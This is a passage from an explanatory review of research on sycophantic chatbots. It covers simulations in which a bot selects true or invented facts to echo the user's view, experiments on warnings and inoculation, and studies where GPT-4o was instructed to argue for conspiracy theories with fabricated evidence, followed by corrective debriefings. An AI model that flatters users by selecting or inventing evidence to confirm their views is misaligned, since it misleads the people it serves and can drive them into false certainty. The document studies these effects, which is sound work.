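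Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the adviser agrees with everybody. If she is right, the chance of a "yes" is halfway between 1 and 0.8, or 0.9. If she is wrong, it is halfway between 1 and 0.2, or 0.6. A "yes" is now only 1.5 times as likely if she is right, so her odds rise to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. A "no" would still count as much as one from an honest adviser and lower her confidence to 27%, because an adviser who agrees with everybody never says "no".

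Discounting the AI's agreement is harder when she keeps asking. Suppose she asks from a new angle each time, so that an impartial adviser would look at fresh evidence, and the AI always answers "yes". The table shows how sure she would be.

| Number of times the adviser agrees | She trusts the adviser | She is suspicious but counts each "yes" as fresh evidence | She sees that one habit may explain every "yes" |
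|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 96% | 77% | 70% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 92% | 67% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99% | 62% |

In the last column, she also revises her opinion of the adviser. An impartial adviser would probably have said "no" at some point, so after five agreements the chance that this one agrees with everybody has risen from 50% to 84%. Each "yes" after the second lowers her confidence in her claim, back towards the 60% she started with.

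A suspicious user who discounts each "yes" but counts it separately still ends up at 92% after five, because she treats the answers as if they came from five different advisers. A banner tells her to doubt the answers, but it doesn't warn her against this mistake or give her the numbers she needs to calculate the discount. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which asks how far a chatbot should defer to its users, points out that the quantities Bayes' rule needs are usually unknown in ordinary conversation. Users have the same problem when they decide how far to believe the chatbot.

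Many people count the same information more than once. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) gave people reports that partly repeated one another. They scored each person's answers from 0, for allowing fully for the repetition, to 1, for treating the repeated information as new. The median was 0.68. Higher stakes barely helped (0.65), but in a much simpler version of the task, the median fell to 0. Each group had only about 47 people, but the pattern suggests that people can avoid double counting when the problem is easy enough, which is not the case in a long chat about a friendship.

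### A simulated user and a flattering bot

Chandra and colleagues, at MIT and the University of Washington, simulated the whole exchange in February 2026. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* gives a plain account of the work. The simulated user wants to know which of two statements is true, for instance whether a vaccine is safe or dangerous, and starts out undecided at 50%. Each conversation has 100 rounds, and each round has four steps:

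1. The user states an opinion. The surer she is of one side, the more often she states it.
2. The bot looks up two facts. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. The bot chooses what to report. An impartial reply gives one of the two facts, picked at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever would do most to strengthen the opinion that the user has just stated.
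4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The sycophancy rate is the chance that a given reply is sycophantic rather than impartial. In one version the bot can make up facts, while in another it can only choose between the two real ones.

A naive user assumes that every reply is impartial, while an informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic reply is chosen but not how often the bot gives one. The informed user starts by treating every rate of sycophancy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then revises that estimate along with her belief as the conversation goes on. She represents someone who has read a perfect warning and applies it with perfect statistical reasoning.

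Chandra and colleagues call a conversation a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false statement at any point. With these settings, a naive user reaches that threshold once she has heard 12 more reports for the false statement than for the true one. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate.

When naive users talked to a bot that could invent facts, catastrophic spirals were very rare if the bot was impartial, clearly more common at a sycophancy rate of only 10%, and happened in half of all conversations at 100%. At that rate, the truth has no effect on what the bot reports, so the user becomes certain of whichever side she happened to lean towards at the start.

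False reports were only part of the cause. Chandra and colleagues also tried a bot that made up random facts regardless of the user's opinion. It misled naive users too, but less often than the flattering bot at every rate above zero. A random falsehood is as likely to weaken the user's opinion as to strengthen it, while flattery keeps reinforcing the opinion it has helped to create.

Informed users did far better. Catastrophic spirals occurred in no more than one or two conversations in a hundred at any sycophancy rate. But they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when the sycophancy rate was between 10% and 50%. From 60% upwards they became less frequent, because users usually noticed the flattery and stopped learning from the bot, so their confidence stayed near 50%.

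A moderately sycophantic bot is the most dangerous kind for an informed user. Most of its replies are honest, so she is right to learn something from them. But sometimes the first few facts happen to suggest the wrong conclusion, and she starts to favor it. The bot's flattering replies then add more support, and the evidence looks just as it would if she were right.

This result is more encouraging than those of the banner experiments, in which warnings changed people's judgments of their quarrels slightly or not at all. It suggests that the warnings failed for some reason other than the information they gave, since someone who could make full use of the fact that chatbots flatter would benefit greatly from being told.

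### How true statements mislead

Limiting the bot to real facts also made spirals less frequent among naive users. But spirals still became more common as the sycophancy rate rose, and even at a 10% rate they were significantly more common than with an impartial bot.

In the simulation, a fully sycophantic bot with two real facts can support the user unless both go against her. If she states the false opinion, each fact has a 60% chance of going against her, so both do 36% of the time, and the bot can support her the other 64%. The same reasoning gives the rest of this table.

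| How often the bot's report supports the user | Impartial bot | Bot that always picks a supportive fact if it has one |
|---|---|---|
| She states the true opinion | 60% | 84% |
| She states the false opinion | 40% | 64% |

A naive user who holds the false opinion should hear more evidence against it than for it, but the selective bot gives her more evidence for it. Every report she hears is accurate, so she would find no errors by checking the bot's facts.

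The table also helps explain why, for informed users, the bot that told only the truth was more dangerous than the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that its flattery is harder to detect, and the percentages are consistent with this. A bot that invents facts can support the user every time, which soon looks suspicious because an impartial bot would do that ten times in a row less than 1% of the time, even if she were right. When she is wrong, a bot that selects which true facts to share supports her 64% of the time, close to the 60% rate at which an impartial bot supports her when she is right. If she only ever states one opinion, she would need roughly a thousand rounds to tell these two situations apart reliably.

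The user could state the opposite opinion to find out much sooner whether she was right and the bot is impartial, or she was wrong and the bot is selective. The bot would support her new opinion only 40% of the time in the first case, but 84% in the second. Switching sides is her most useful test, but the simulated user does it less and less often as she becomes more certain, which is when she comes to need it.

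*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) proposes a similar check. The user opens several separate conversations on a question they are undecided about and leans slightly one way or the other in each. If the evidence the bot gives shifts to match the user's leaning, the bot may be sycophantic. The woman could do this by opening a new chat and describing the weekend as her friend would. The chat needs to be new because the bot could otherwise use her first account to work out which side she is really on.

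The simulation doesn't show how much less influence a real chatbot would have if its developers told it to use only accurate claims. Researchers have since tested this on people.

### Evidence made to fit the user's guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, also from February 2026, Batista and Griffiths describe the problem differently. Their user has seen a little evidence, settles on one of several possible explanations and tells the AI. A sycophantic AI replies with examples drawn from the world as it would be if the user's guess were right, whereas an unbiased AI would draw them from the world as it is. The user doesn't know this and treats each example as independent support.

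The reasoning is circular, since the user's guess produced the evidence that now seems to confirm it. Batista and Griffiths prove that one such exchange leaves the average belief across many users unchanged. Suppose, using the numbers from the worked example, that many people each give explanation A a probability of 60% and explanation B 40%, and that an example pointing to A has a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. Six in ten people tell the AI they favour A, and the rest say B. After one reply, 56% of them have seen an example pointing to A and are now 86% sure of A. The other 44% have seen one pointing to B and are now only 27% sure of A, so the average is still 60%.

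But each person's belief has changed. Someone who stays with A keeps receiving examples that fit A until she is almost certain of it, and the same happens with B. In the end, about 60% of people are almost certain of A and 40% are almost certain of B, whichever is true. Misjudging where the examples come from is enough to cause this, even in people who are not biased or vain.

An informed user could discount this kind of AI more easily than the selective bot. If she knew that the AI built every example from her own guess, she could ignore them all and stay at 60%, because they would carry no information about the world. The selective bot's examples are true and do carry some information, so she would have to work out how much weight to give them rather than ignore them.

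### The hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 number puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. Most people guess something too narrow, such as "numbers that go up by two". In this version the rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The first sequence was the same for everyone, and GPT-5.1 supplied the other two.

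The groups differed in the instructions the AI received. Four of them bear most directly on the theory:

| Sequences the AI gave | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers from a fixed list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on which sequences to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

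The paper emphasises the comparison between random sequences and the AI without special instructions. People found the rule five times less often with the AI, a large difference (23.6 percentage points, with an interval from 13.2 to 34.0), but the researchers had not preregistered this comparison. One of the preregistered comparisons was between sequences chosen to fit a guess and sequences chosen to break it. The difference in how often people found the rule was in the expected direction but was not statistically significant.

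About 16% of the random group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose sequences fitted their guesses. People who were stuck may have been more likely to give up, which would inflate the random group's success rate. But even if everyone who left had failed, more than a fifth of the random group would still have found the rule.

The confidence results support the theory, with one qualification. People who used the AI without special instructions became only 5.4 points more confident, while confidence in the random group fell by more than half the scale. Most people in the random group also failed to find the rule, but they learned that they hadn't found it. So the ordinary chatbot did harm mainly by keeping people from seeing surprising results that would have made them doubt a wrong guess, and only slightly by making them surer of it.

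A fifth group used an AI that praised their thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to show. In this group 11.8% found the rule, so on these figures praise did no more harm than the ordinary chatbot's choice of examples. As in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, a warning about flattery would have pointed people to the wrong problem, because someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and is shown 8-10-12 has been neither praised nor told anything false.

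The experiment gave participants no warning, so it can't show whether informed participants would have done better. It also took only about five minutes, and little depended on the answer. Batista and Griffiths are unsure whether the effect would be weaker for political and social beliefs, because people hold them more firmly, or stronger, because developers train chatbots heavily to avoid giving offence.

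### People who know what they are not being shown

Other experiments have told people exactly how their evidence was selected, which is much more than a banner tells them. In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), a computer drew six numbers between 50 and 150, and participants had to estimate the average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers that agreed with their guess, and added others only if needed to reach three. Everyone had to answer questions about this procedure correctly before starting.

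Suppose a participant guesses "above 100" and ends up with 130, 110, 150 and 110 on the screen, which average 125. But she knows the two missing numbers must be below 100, and numbers below 100 average 70 in this game. Counting each missing number as 70 brings the estimate down to about 107.

Many participants averaged only the numbers they could see. Most of those who followed a consistent method either corrected perfectly for the missing numbers or ignored them entirely. When Enke added a short on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they could not see, neglect fell by about half. So for many people, the missing numbers had not come to mind, even though they had just shown that they understood the rules.

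Lawyers' arguments produce a similar result. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave some people the arguments for only one side of a legal dispute and asked them to predict how many jurors would favour the plaintiff after seeing both sides. Their predictions leaned towards the side they had read, and they were more confident but generally less accurate than people who had read both sides.

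This kind of knowledge is more useful than a sycophancy warning because it covers which evidence is missing as well as the source's bias, yet many of Enke's participants still made no allowance for it. A warning might do more if it prompted users to ask what the chatbot had left out. But Enke's participants could use an average to estimate a missing number, and the woman has no such average for what her friend might have said.

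### What the models leave out

The Decoder reports that Chandra and colleagues see their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist flattery. That holds for people who take a chatbot's replies as seriously as the simulated user does. A stubborn person who hardly listens is less rational by the model's standard but would be harder to mislead, so the limit needn't apply to her.

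The simulated user also never changes how she uses the bot. She doesn't get bored, grow fond of it or stop asking. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to the chat logs of people who had shown delusional thinking. Their model allows influence between person and chatbot to build up and fade. If influence fades, the length of the gaps between conversations matters as well as the number of replies. A simulation that adds up evidence without forgetting any can't capture this.

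With the settings Chandra and colleagues chose, eight rounds of unbroken agreement would raise a naive user's confidence from 50% to 96%, which falls short of a catastrophic spiral. The live chats about quarrels lasted only eight turns, so they could not have produced the spirals the simulation describes. The simulation may be a better guide to the rare people who talk to a chatbot for weeks. The Decoder recounts one such case from the paper, that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who recognised that the chatbot was flattering him but still came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. Neither a single case nor a simulation can show how often this happens.

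The claim in the simulation is also simpler than most real ones, because it is either true or false and every fact has the same known strength. There is no agreed way to settle whether "I was right to leave her out" is true, and the reasons supporting it vary in weight. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot supported the user's leaning about as often as the selective bot does (62% against 64%), yet people moved away from their leanings. Under a model that gives every report equal weight, they would have moved toward them.

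The simulated user hears only from the chatbot. Most people who consult a chatbot about a quarrel can also talk to friends, relatives and the other person involved, though a chatbot that agrees with them may make them less inclined to do so.

### What would break the spiral

The loop depends on the bot's replies following the user's opinion, so the surest way to break it is to build a bot whose replies don't. A user can weaken the loop herself by not stating her opinion. If the woman asked how a friend might feel after learning about a trip from photographs, without saying whose trip it was, the chatbot would have less to agree with.

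Outside evidence can also break it. Ghosh and colleagues show this with an equation for how a belief changes over time:

change in belief = *aH* − (pull back to the user's usual view) − *kμ*

Here *H* is the strength of the belief, measured as the logarithm of its odds and positive when she leans towards the false view. The feedback, *a*, is the chatbot's tendency to echo her multiplied by her liking for flattery. The last term is the outside evidence, where *μ* is how authentic it is and *k* is how much weight she gives it. When she has no prior tilt and the feedback is weak, her belief settles back in the middle. Above a threshold of feedback, the middle becomes unstable and she ends up firmly on one side or the other. Outside evidence can still push her out of the false view if it is strong enough to overcome the feedback, but the more sycophantic the chatbot, the more evidence this takes.

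If the chatbot picks evidence to suit her, then whenever she leans the wrong way, the last term changes sign and adds to the feedback. Sources the chatbot supplies may therefore do nothing to correct her, even when they are genuine. The equation is less helpful for judging the value of a warning, because Ghosh and colleagues define an informed user as one whose liking for flattery is close to zero, which makes her immune by assumption. They also did not estimate any of the quantities from real people.

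The worked example suggests roughly how much outside evidence a user might need. Suppose she is 99% sure of something false and consults people as reliable as the impartial adviser, who each tell her she is wrong. If she trusts them and they reached their views independently, three would lower her confidence to 61% and a fourth would lower it to 28%. Friends who have heard only her side of the story don't count as independent, and neither does a second chatbot trained in the same way as the first.

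## When does a warning or lesson given beforehand protect people?

Advance warnings have worked best when an AI argued against something people already believed. In the clearest experiments, a short notice shown before the chat removed a quarter to a half of the AI's influence. Nobody has shown that a notice does as much against an AI that agrees with the user. It may do less because people argue back when they feel challenged, and an agreeing AI doesn't challenge them.

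### How inoculation works

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. People who see a weak attack on their beliefs and how to answer it should cope better with a strong attack later. According to *Vaccination against misinformation* (Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues, 2022), a forewarning must first make people feel that their belief is in danger, or they have no reason to prepare. The refutation then presents a weakened challenge and explains what is wrong with it. Reading ready-made counterarguments seems to work about as well as writing one's own.

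Teaching people about a misleading technique, rather than one false claim, can also protect them. In one climate experiment described by Buczel and colleagues, people learned how the tobacco industry had misled the public, then read an article that gave a lone dissenter the same standing as the scientific consensus. The lesson neutralised the article's effect, although it also told people what the consensus was. Technique lessons can be short enough for social media, and van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) tested one as an Instagram video in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*.

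It is hard to make people feel endangered by an AI that agrees with them. If a woman thinks she was right to leave her friend out of a weekend trip, a chatbot that agrees with her does not threaten that belief.

### Inoculation before a correction

Inoculation can make a later correction more effective. Buczel and colleagues had 137 people, most of them students, read six short stories, including a version of the warehouse fire. About half first went through an inoculation, which began with a warning adapted from the 2010 minibus experiment. This group then read about a debate over banning a substance used in food, learned that several research teams had found it completely safe, and rated whether it should be banned. Their average rating was 3.6 out of 10, and the researchers told each person how far the false claim had swayed them. The inoculation ended with more examples of false claims,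 their refutations, and an explanation of why people keep relying on such claims.

In three of the stories, somebody withdrew a false claim. The table shows how inoculation changed how often people used the claim in their answers. Buczel and colleagues report test statistics, which convert to these values of *d* if the two groups were the same size.

| Who withdrew the claim | Example from a story about doping in football | Effect of inoculation (*d*) |
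|---|---|---|
| An independent expert | Director of an anti-doping committee | −1.0 |
| A well-meaning person without inside knowledge | Sports commentator | −0.4 |
| An insider with something to gain | The player's manager | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Nobody, because the story never made the claim | | −0.5 |

After a correction from an independent expert, inoculated people used the false claim about as rarely as they did in stories that had never contained it. But inoculation also made people less likely to suggest such a cause when no one had mentioned it (last row), so part of the improvement may be general caution. Inoculated people also seem to have become more selective about which corrections they accepted, since they used the false claim about as often after the manager's denial as when nobody had withdrawn it.

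No group received the warning without the rest of the lesson, so the experiment can't show which part helped. The benefit was largest when a trustworthy correction followed. The chatbot won't provide that correction, but if someone who had been on the trip later told the woman that her friend had been looking forward to it, an earlier lesson might help her accept that.

### Election rumours and fading protection

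Some of the research that Buczel and colleagues review found that inoculation protects people for weeks or months, but other studies found otherwise. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) measured how this protection faded in a large group. Shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, they gave some registered voters material written by GPT-4o that refuted rumours about either non-citizens voting or dead people on the voter rolls. A control group read about neutral topics, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read published articles that made the false claims.

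| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 10 | Effect straight afterwards (5,432 people) | Effect after the election (4,385 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumours the lesson refuted | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in the rumours on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national election | +0.16 | +0.08 (not significant) |

Roughly a week later, the effect on the refuted rumours had dropped from 0.32 to 0.20, about five-eighths of its original size. This drop is within the margin of error, so protection may have faded by more than this or hardly at all. The loss of confidence in the election result is harder to interpret, because between the two surveys people learned who had won, which changed their answers far more than the lesson had.

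The lesson had a larger effect on rumours it did not cover than on those it did. This may be because participants read articles promoting the rumours in their own lesson but none promoting the others.

Linegar and colleagues gave some people an article and others the same material through a chatbot. The article reduced belief in the rumours about as much, so a conversation may not be worth the extra cost. However, only 624 people received an article, so the experiment could have missed a difference of about 0.3 points between the two formats, which is nearly the whole effect of the lesson.

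The lesson also worked on people inclined to believe the rumours. Republicans' belief started at about 7 out of 10 and fell by 0.31 immediately after the lesson, about as much as Democrats' did. So a lesson given beforehand can weaken an existing belief as well as defend one, at least when it supplies facts about the claim.

### A general warning about AI persuasion

Orchinik and Rand tested a much shorter treatment that contained no facts about the topic. They warned people that AI can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt it to "persuade or manipulate", and that it may emphasise one side of an issue. Their two experiments, with 3,208 Americans in total, were the most complete test of such a warning in September 2026.

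In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second study, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with xAI's Grok 4.5. People rated their opinions from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The AI tried to raise ratings that started below 40 and lower those that started above 60. For ratings in between, the researchers chose the direction at random.

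The general warning reduced the AI's effect by 1.81 points in the housing experiment (interval 0.74 to 2.89) and by 3.23 points in the second experiment (−0.04 to 6.51). Some people in the second experiment were also told which side the AI would argue for. Their warning reduced the effect by 3.50 points, which is not significantly more than the general warning did, so the general warning seems to have been enough.

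Across both experiments, the warnings reduced opinion change by 48.1% (36.8% to 59.5%). People's trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. The warnings may have made people more careful in the conversation without making them distrust AI in general.

### Why a half can look like a quarter

Orchinik and Rand also report a combined reduction of 2.06 points. That is only 24% of the 8.42 points that people moved, on average, in the AI's direction without a warning.

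Both summaries use the same 32 comparisons, two from the housing experiment and 30 from the political questions (15 questions with two warnings each). For the percentage, Orchinik and Rand divided each reduction by how far unwarned people moved in the same comparison, then averaged the results. For the points, they averaged the reductions directly. Both averages gave more weight to more precise comparisons.

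In an invented example of how the answers can differ, an AI moves people 4 points on housing and 12 points on immigration, and a warning removes half of each, or 2 points and 6 points. If the housing result gets 90% of the weight because it is more precise, the average reduction is 2.4 points. The average movement, counting both topics equally, is 8 points. Dividing 2.4 by 8 gives 30%, although the warning removed half of the movement on each topic.

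Something similar probably happened here. The housing estimate was about three times as precise as those from the second experiment, and the combined figure of 2.06 is close to the housing result of 1.81. The 8.42 seems to give more weight to topics on which people moved further, and it is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.50 to 16.34. A quarter is therefore probably too low.

But 48.1% may overstate the share of the effect that the warning removed. The second experiment had only about 27 people per topic in each group. If the unwarned people on one topic happened to move unusually far, the warning would appear to remove a larger share of the effect there, and the method would tend to give that comparison more weight. The percentage is also more than eight standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) from zero, while the estimate in points is only three standard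 errors from zero, a surprisingly large gap for two summaries of the same conversations.

People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Some of the 8.42 points may therefore not be due to the AI. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the AI's real influence. The evidence seems compatible with a share anywhere from a quarter to a half.

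### A warning that protected mistaken beliefs

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue against economic misconceptions that people held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. They randomly divided 2,144 Americans into four groups. One group saw no notice before the three-round chat, and another read about a general bias that AI companies try to correct. The other two read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. One of these two groups also saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

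Without a notice, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest notice, it fell by 0.86 points, so the notice reduced persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). The milder notice about the other party reduced persuasion by 23%. The share of people who completely abandoned the misconception was 34.4% without a notice and 22.1% with the strongest one.

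The AI was presenting economists' consensus, so here the warning did harm. It gave people a reason to resist without helping them tell whether the AI was right. Orchinik and Rand chose issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they did not test whether their warning also makes people resist accurate information.

### Opposing and agreeing AI compared

These results look much better than those for the banners on an agreeing AI, but the experiments differed in several ways at once.

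| | Orchinik and Rand | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Ibrahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side the AI took | Mostly against the user | Against the user | With the user |
| Risk the warning described | AI may try to persuade and select information | ChatGPT favours the other party | AI may agree when the user is wrong |
| Topic | Politics | Economic policy | The user's own conduct |
| Timing | Before the chat | Before the chat | Throughout the chat |
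| Opinion measured before the chat? | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row matters because earlier ratings make an experiment more precise. If opinions in Orchinik and Rand's experiments had a spread of 25 points, a reduction of 2.06 points would equal a *d* of about 0.08. The sycophancy warnings lowered people's sense of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09. So the two kinds of warning may have shifted opinions by similar amounts. One result may look like a success because the researchers measured it more precisely and expressed it as a share of the AI's influence.

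DiGiuseppe and Robison's result is harder to explain this way. Their strongest notice had an effect of about *d* = 0.24, which is larger than the upper limit for either sycophancy warning. It was also more pointed, since it told people that the AI sided with their political opponents.

The topic alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because warning labels also failed to reduce overconfidence in Marvel and Ju's study of political discussions with an agreeing AI. Timing could matter, since people may pay more attention to a paragraph they read before a chat than to a banner above the messages. Wording could matter too. A notice about one-sided information tells people to look for what is missing, while a notice about agreement tells them only that the AI approves easily.

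### Do warnings make people argue back?

Whether a warning protects people may depend less on its wording or timing than on whether the AI argues against their view or agrees with it. According to this hypothesis, a forewarning works by making people argue back. Someone who expects an AI to attack her view thinks of reasons for holding it and objections to the other side, and these compete with what the AI tells her. If the AI agrees with her, she would instead need reasons why she was wrong, and she has fewer of those and less desire to find them.

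DiGiuseppe and Robison found some support for the first half of this. They used a second AI to compare the chat transcripts and found that people who had seen the strongest notice wrote more and argued more. These people showed little sign of giving up on the conversation or simply dismissing what ChatGPT told them. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to argue, so arguing may have been a sign of resistance rather than its cause.

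Hedrih reports that people tend to see bias in chatbots that disagree with them but not in ones that agree. A warning about an opposing AI therefore confirms what users already suspect, but to heed a warning about an agreeing AI, they have to doubt something that seems fair.

The hypothesis can't cover every kind of advance lesson. Buczel and colleagues found that inoculation helped even with stories about strangers, where readers had no view to defend. The election lessons weakened belief in rumours that many Republicans were inclined to believe. Both kinds of lesson gave people refutations, which a short warning doesn't. If the hypothesis is right, a lesson for users of an agreeing AI would need to supply objections to their own side or teach them how to find some.

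Nobody appears to have tested the hypothesis directly. A suitable experiment would randomly assign both the AI's side and whether participants see a warning. Participants would rate a political opinion and how certain they were of it, then talk to an AI that argued either for or against that opinion. Before the conversation, half of each group would read Orchinik and Rand's general warning, which suits both groups because it isn't specific to either side.

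If forewarnings work by making people argue back, the warning should reduce the opposing AI's influence much more than the agreeing one's, and only people facing the opposing AI should argue more. If the warning instead makes people discount everything an AI tells them, it should reduce both AIs' influence by a similar share. Repeating the experiment with personal quarrels would test whether the topic affects the result, and showing the sycophancy banner's wording before the chat would help separate the effect of the wording from that of the timing.

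Testing whether a warning protects people from an AI that agrees with them would take many participants. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, agreement made political attitudes only 2.68 percentage points more extreme, so a warning that halved this effect would reduce it by about 1.3 points. If answers varied as much as they did in the housing experiment, an 80% chance of detecting that reduction would require roughly 1,300 people in each group. Orchinik and Rand may already have data for a rough first test, because some people who started between 40 and 60 talked to an AI that pushed them further in the direction they leaned. However, those people had only weak opinions, so they had little to defend.

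### Lessons about how AI works

General lessons about AI have had mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the advice was wrong. Before starting, 19 students read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, while the other 17 read only a general introduction.

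| | Read the full lesson | Read the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected correct advice | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Students who read the lesson did not accept wrong advice significantly less often, but the experiment was too small to show that the lesson failed. The results are compatible with anything from a 27-percentage-point reduction to a 13-point increase. The lesson's clearest effect was harmful, because students who read it rejected correct advice significantly more often. They felt they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations.

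Even when students rejected wrong advice, they found the right answer only 22 out of 69 times across both groups. A user who stops believing a chatbot still needs another way to work out what is true.

Peters and Scharlau gave people increasingly faulty AI advice on classifying images and found that urging them to be sceptical tended to make their performance worse, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from their research centre, TRR 318.

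More active lessons may do better. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people played a language model in training, and AI then persuaded them less often. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of AI in a science task. Neither result shows that people would resist an AI that agreed with them.

The lesson that comes closest to dealing with agreement worked partly by changing what the AI wrote. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught people about AI and how to phrase requests to it, then had them solve a ranking problem with its help. After the lesson, the AI copied users' incorrect rankings less often and gave better advice. But users' mistakes still appeared in some of its replies, and in those cases both the advice and the users' final answers were worse. The woman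 could likewise learn to ask a neutral question about the trip, but she can't tell the chatbot that her friend had kept the weekend free if she doesn't know it herself.

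## Which corrections do undo a belief formed with an AI?

A conversation that rebuts an AI's false claims one by one can undo the belief they produced, at least when the belief is minutes old. Similar conversations have weakened beliefs people already held, and much of the change lasted for weeks or months. Telling people they are wrong without giving reasons has done much less. Nearly all of this evidence comes from conspiracy theories, where a corrector can look up the facts, and nobody appears to have tested such corrections on people's judgments of their own quarrels.

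### Into a conspiracy theory and out again

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. People rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued. They then exchanged a few messages with an AI that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory and allowed to invent evidence. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. The second used the standard version, which argued for conspiracy theories just as readily.

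People who had heard the case for the theory then went through a two-stage debriefing. First, they read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and had to confirm that they understood they had probably seen false claims. Next, they talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o. It had the full text of the earlier conversation, including the first AI's instructions, and its task was to identify and rebut each false claim. Afterwards, people rated the theory a third time.

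| Average change from the starting belief, in points out of 100 | Safeguards removed (1,092 people) | Standard GPT-4o (814 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After the AI argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| After the debriefing that followed | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| After the AI argued against the theory (separate group) | −12.1 | −12.9 |

The debriefing lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, so people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. One participant in the second experiment was initially 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That rose to 99% after the AI made its case and fell to 10% after the debriefing. Most people's beliefs changed much less. A later experiment in the same paper had four newer models argue with people, and the corrections again reversed the effect of the false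 arguments.

The consent form had already warned everyone that information in the study might not be accurate, much like the small print under many chat windows. People's belief still rose by 12 to 14 points. Everyone saw the form, so the experiments can't show whether belief would have risen further without it.

People also rated the AI that argued for the theory as more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and they thought its arguments were stronger and saw no more bias in it. People who see an AI this way have little reason to look for a correction. In these experiments, the researchers gave participants one and required them to go through it.

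### What the debriefing does not settle

Nobody received the written notice without the corrective conversation, and the researchers measured belief only after both. The notice might therefore have caused most of the drop in belief or almost none of it. Belief fell below its starting point, which hints that the conversation mattered, because a notice alone gives people reason to return to their earlier view but not to go below it. But people who have just confirmed that an AI probably misled them may also guess which answer the researchers hope for. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues cite evidence that such guesses rarely distort online experiments.

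Whether the correction "more than undid" the false arguments, as the researchers put it, depends on the comparison. People who heard the false case and then the correction ended with higher belief in the theory than people whose AI had argued against it from the start, by 6.3 points in the first experiment and 9.7 in the second. Some of this gap could be belief that remains after ordinary corrections too. Another possible reason is that the debriefing AI only had to rebut false claims, whereas the other AI made the strongest case it could and was free to invent evidence. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a group that had the same corrective conversation without first hearing the false case.

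The beliefs were also unusually easy to correct. People had been undecided about the theory, had talked to the AI for about five minutes, and were corrected before they could repeat its arguments to anyone. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues report no later measurement, so the correction may not have lasted. In the experiments with invented news stories, corrections lost a good part of their effect within a week.

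A fact-checking system rated only about a quarter of the AI's claims supporting the theories as false (26.5% in the first experiment and 22.8% in the second). Even in the 25% of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the two experiments. A correction that works by rebutting falsehoods has the least to rebut in those conversations, which most resemble a chat with an agreeing AI.

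### Beliefs people already held

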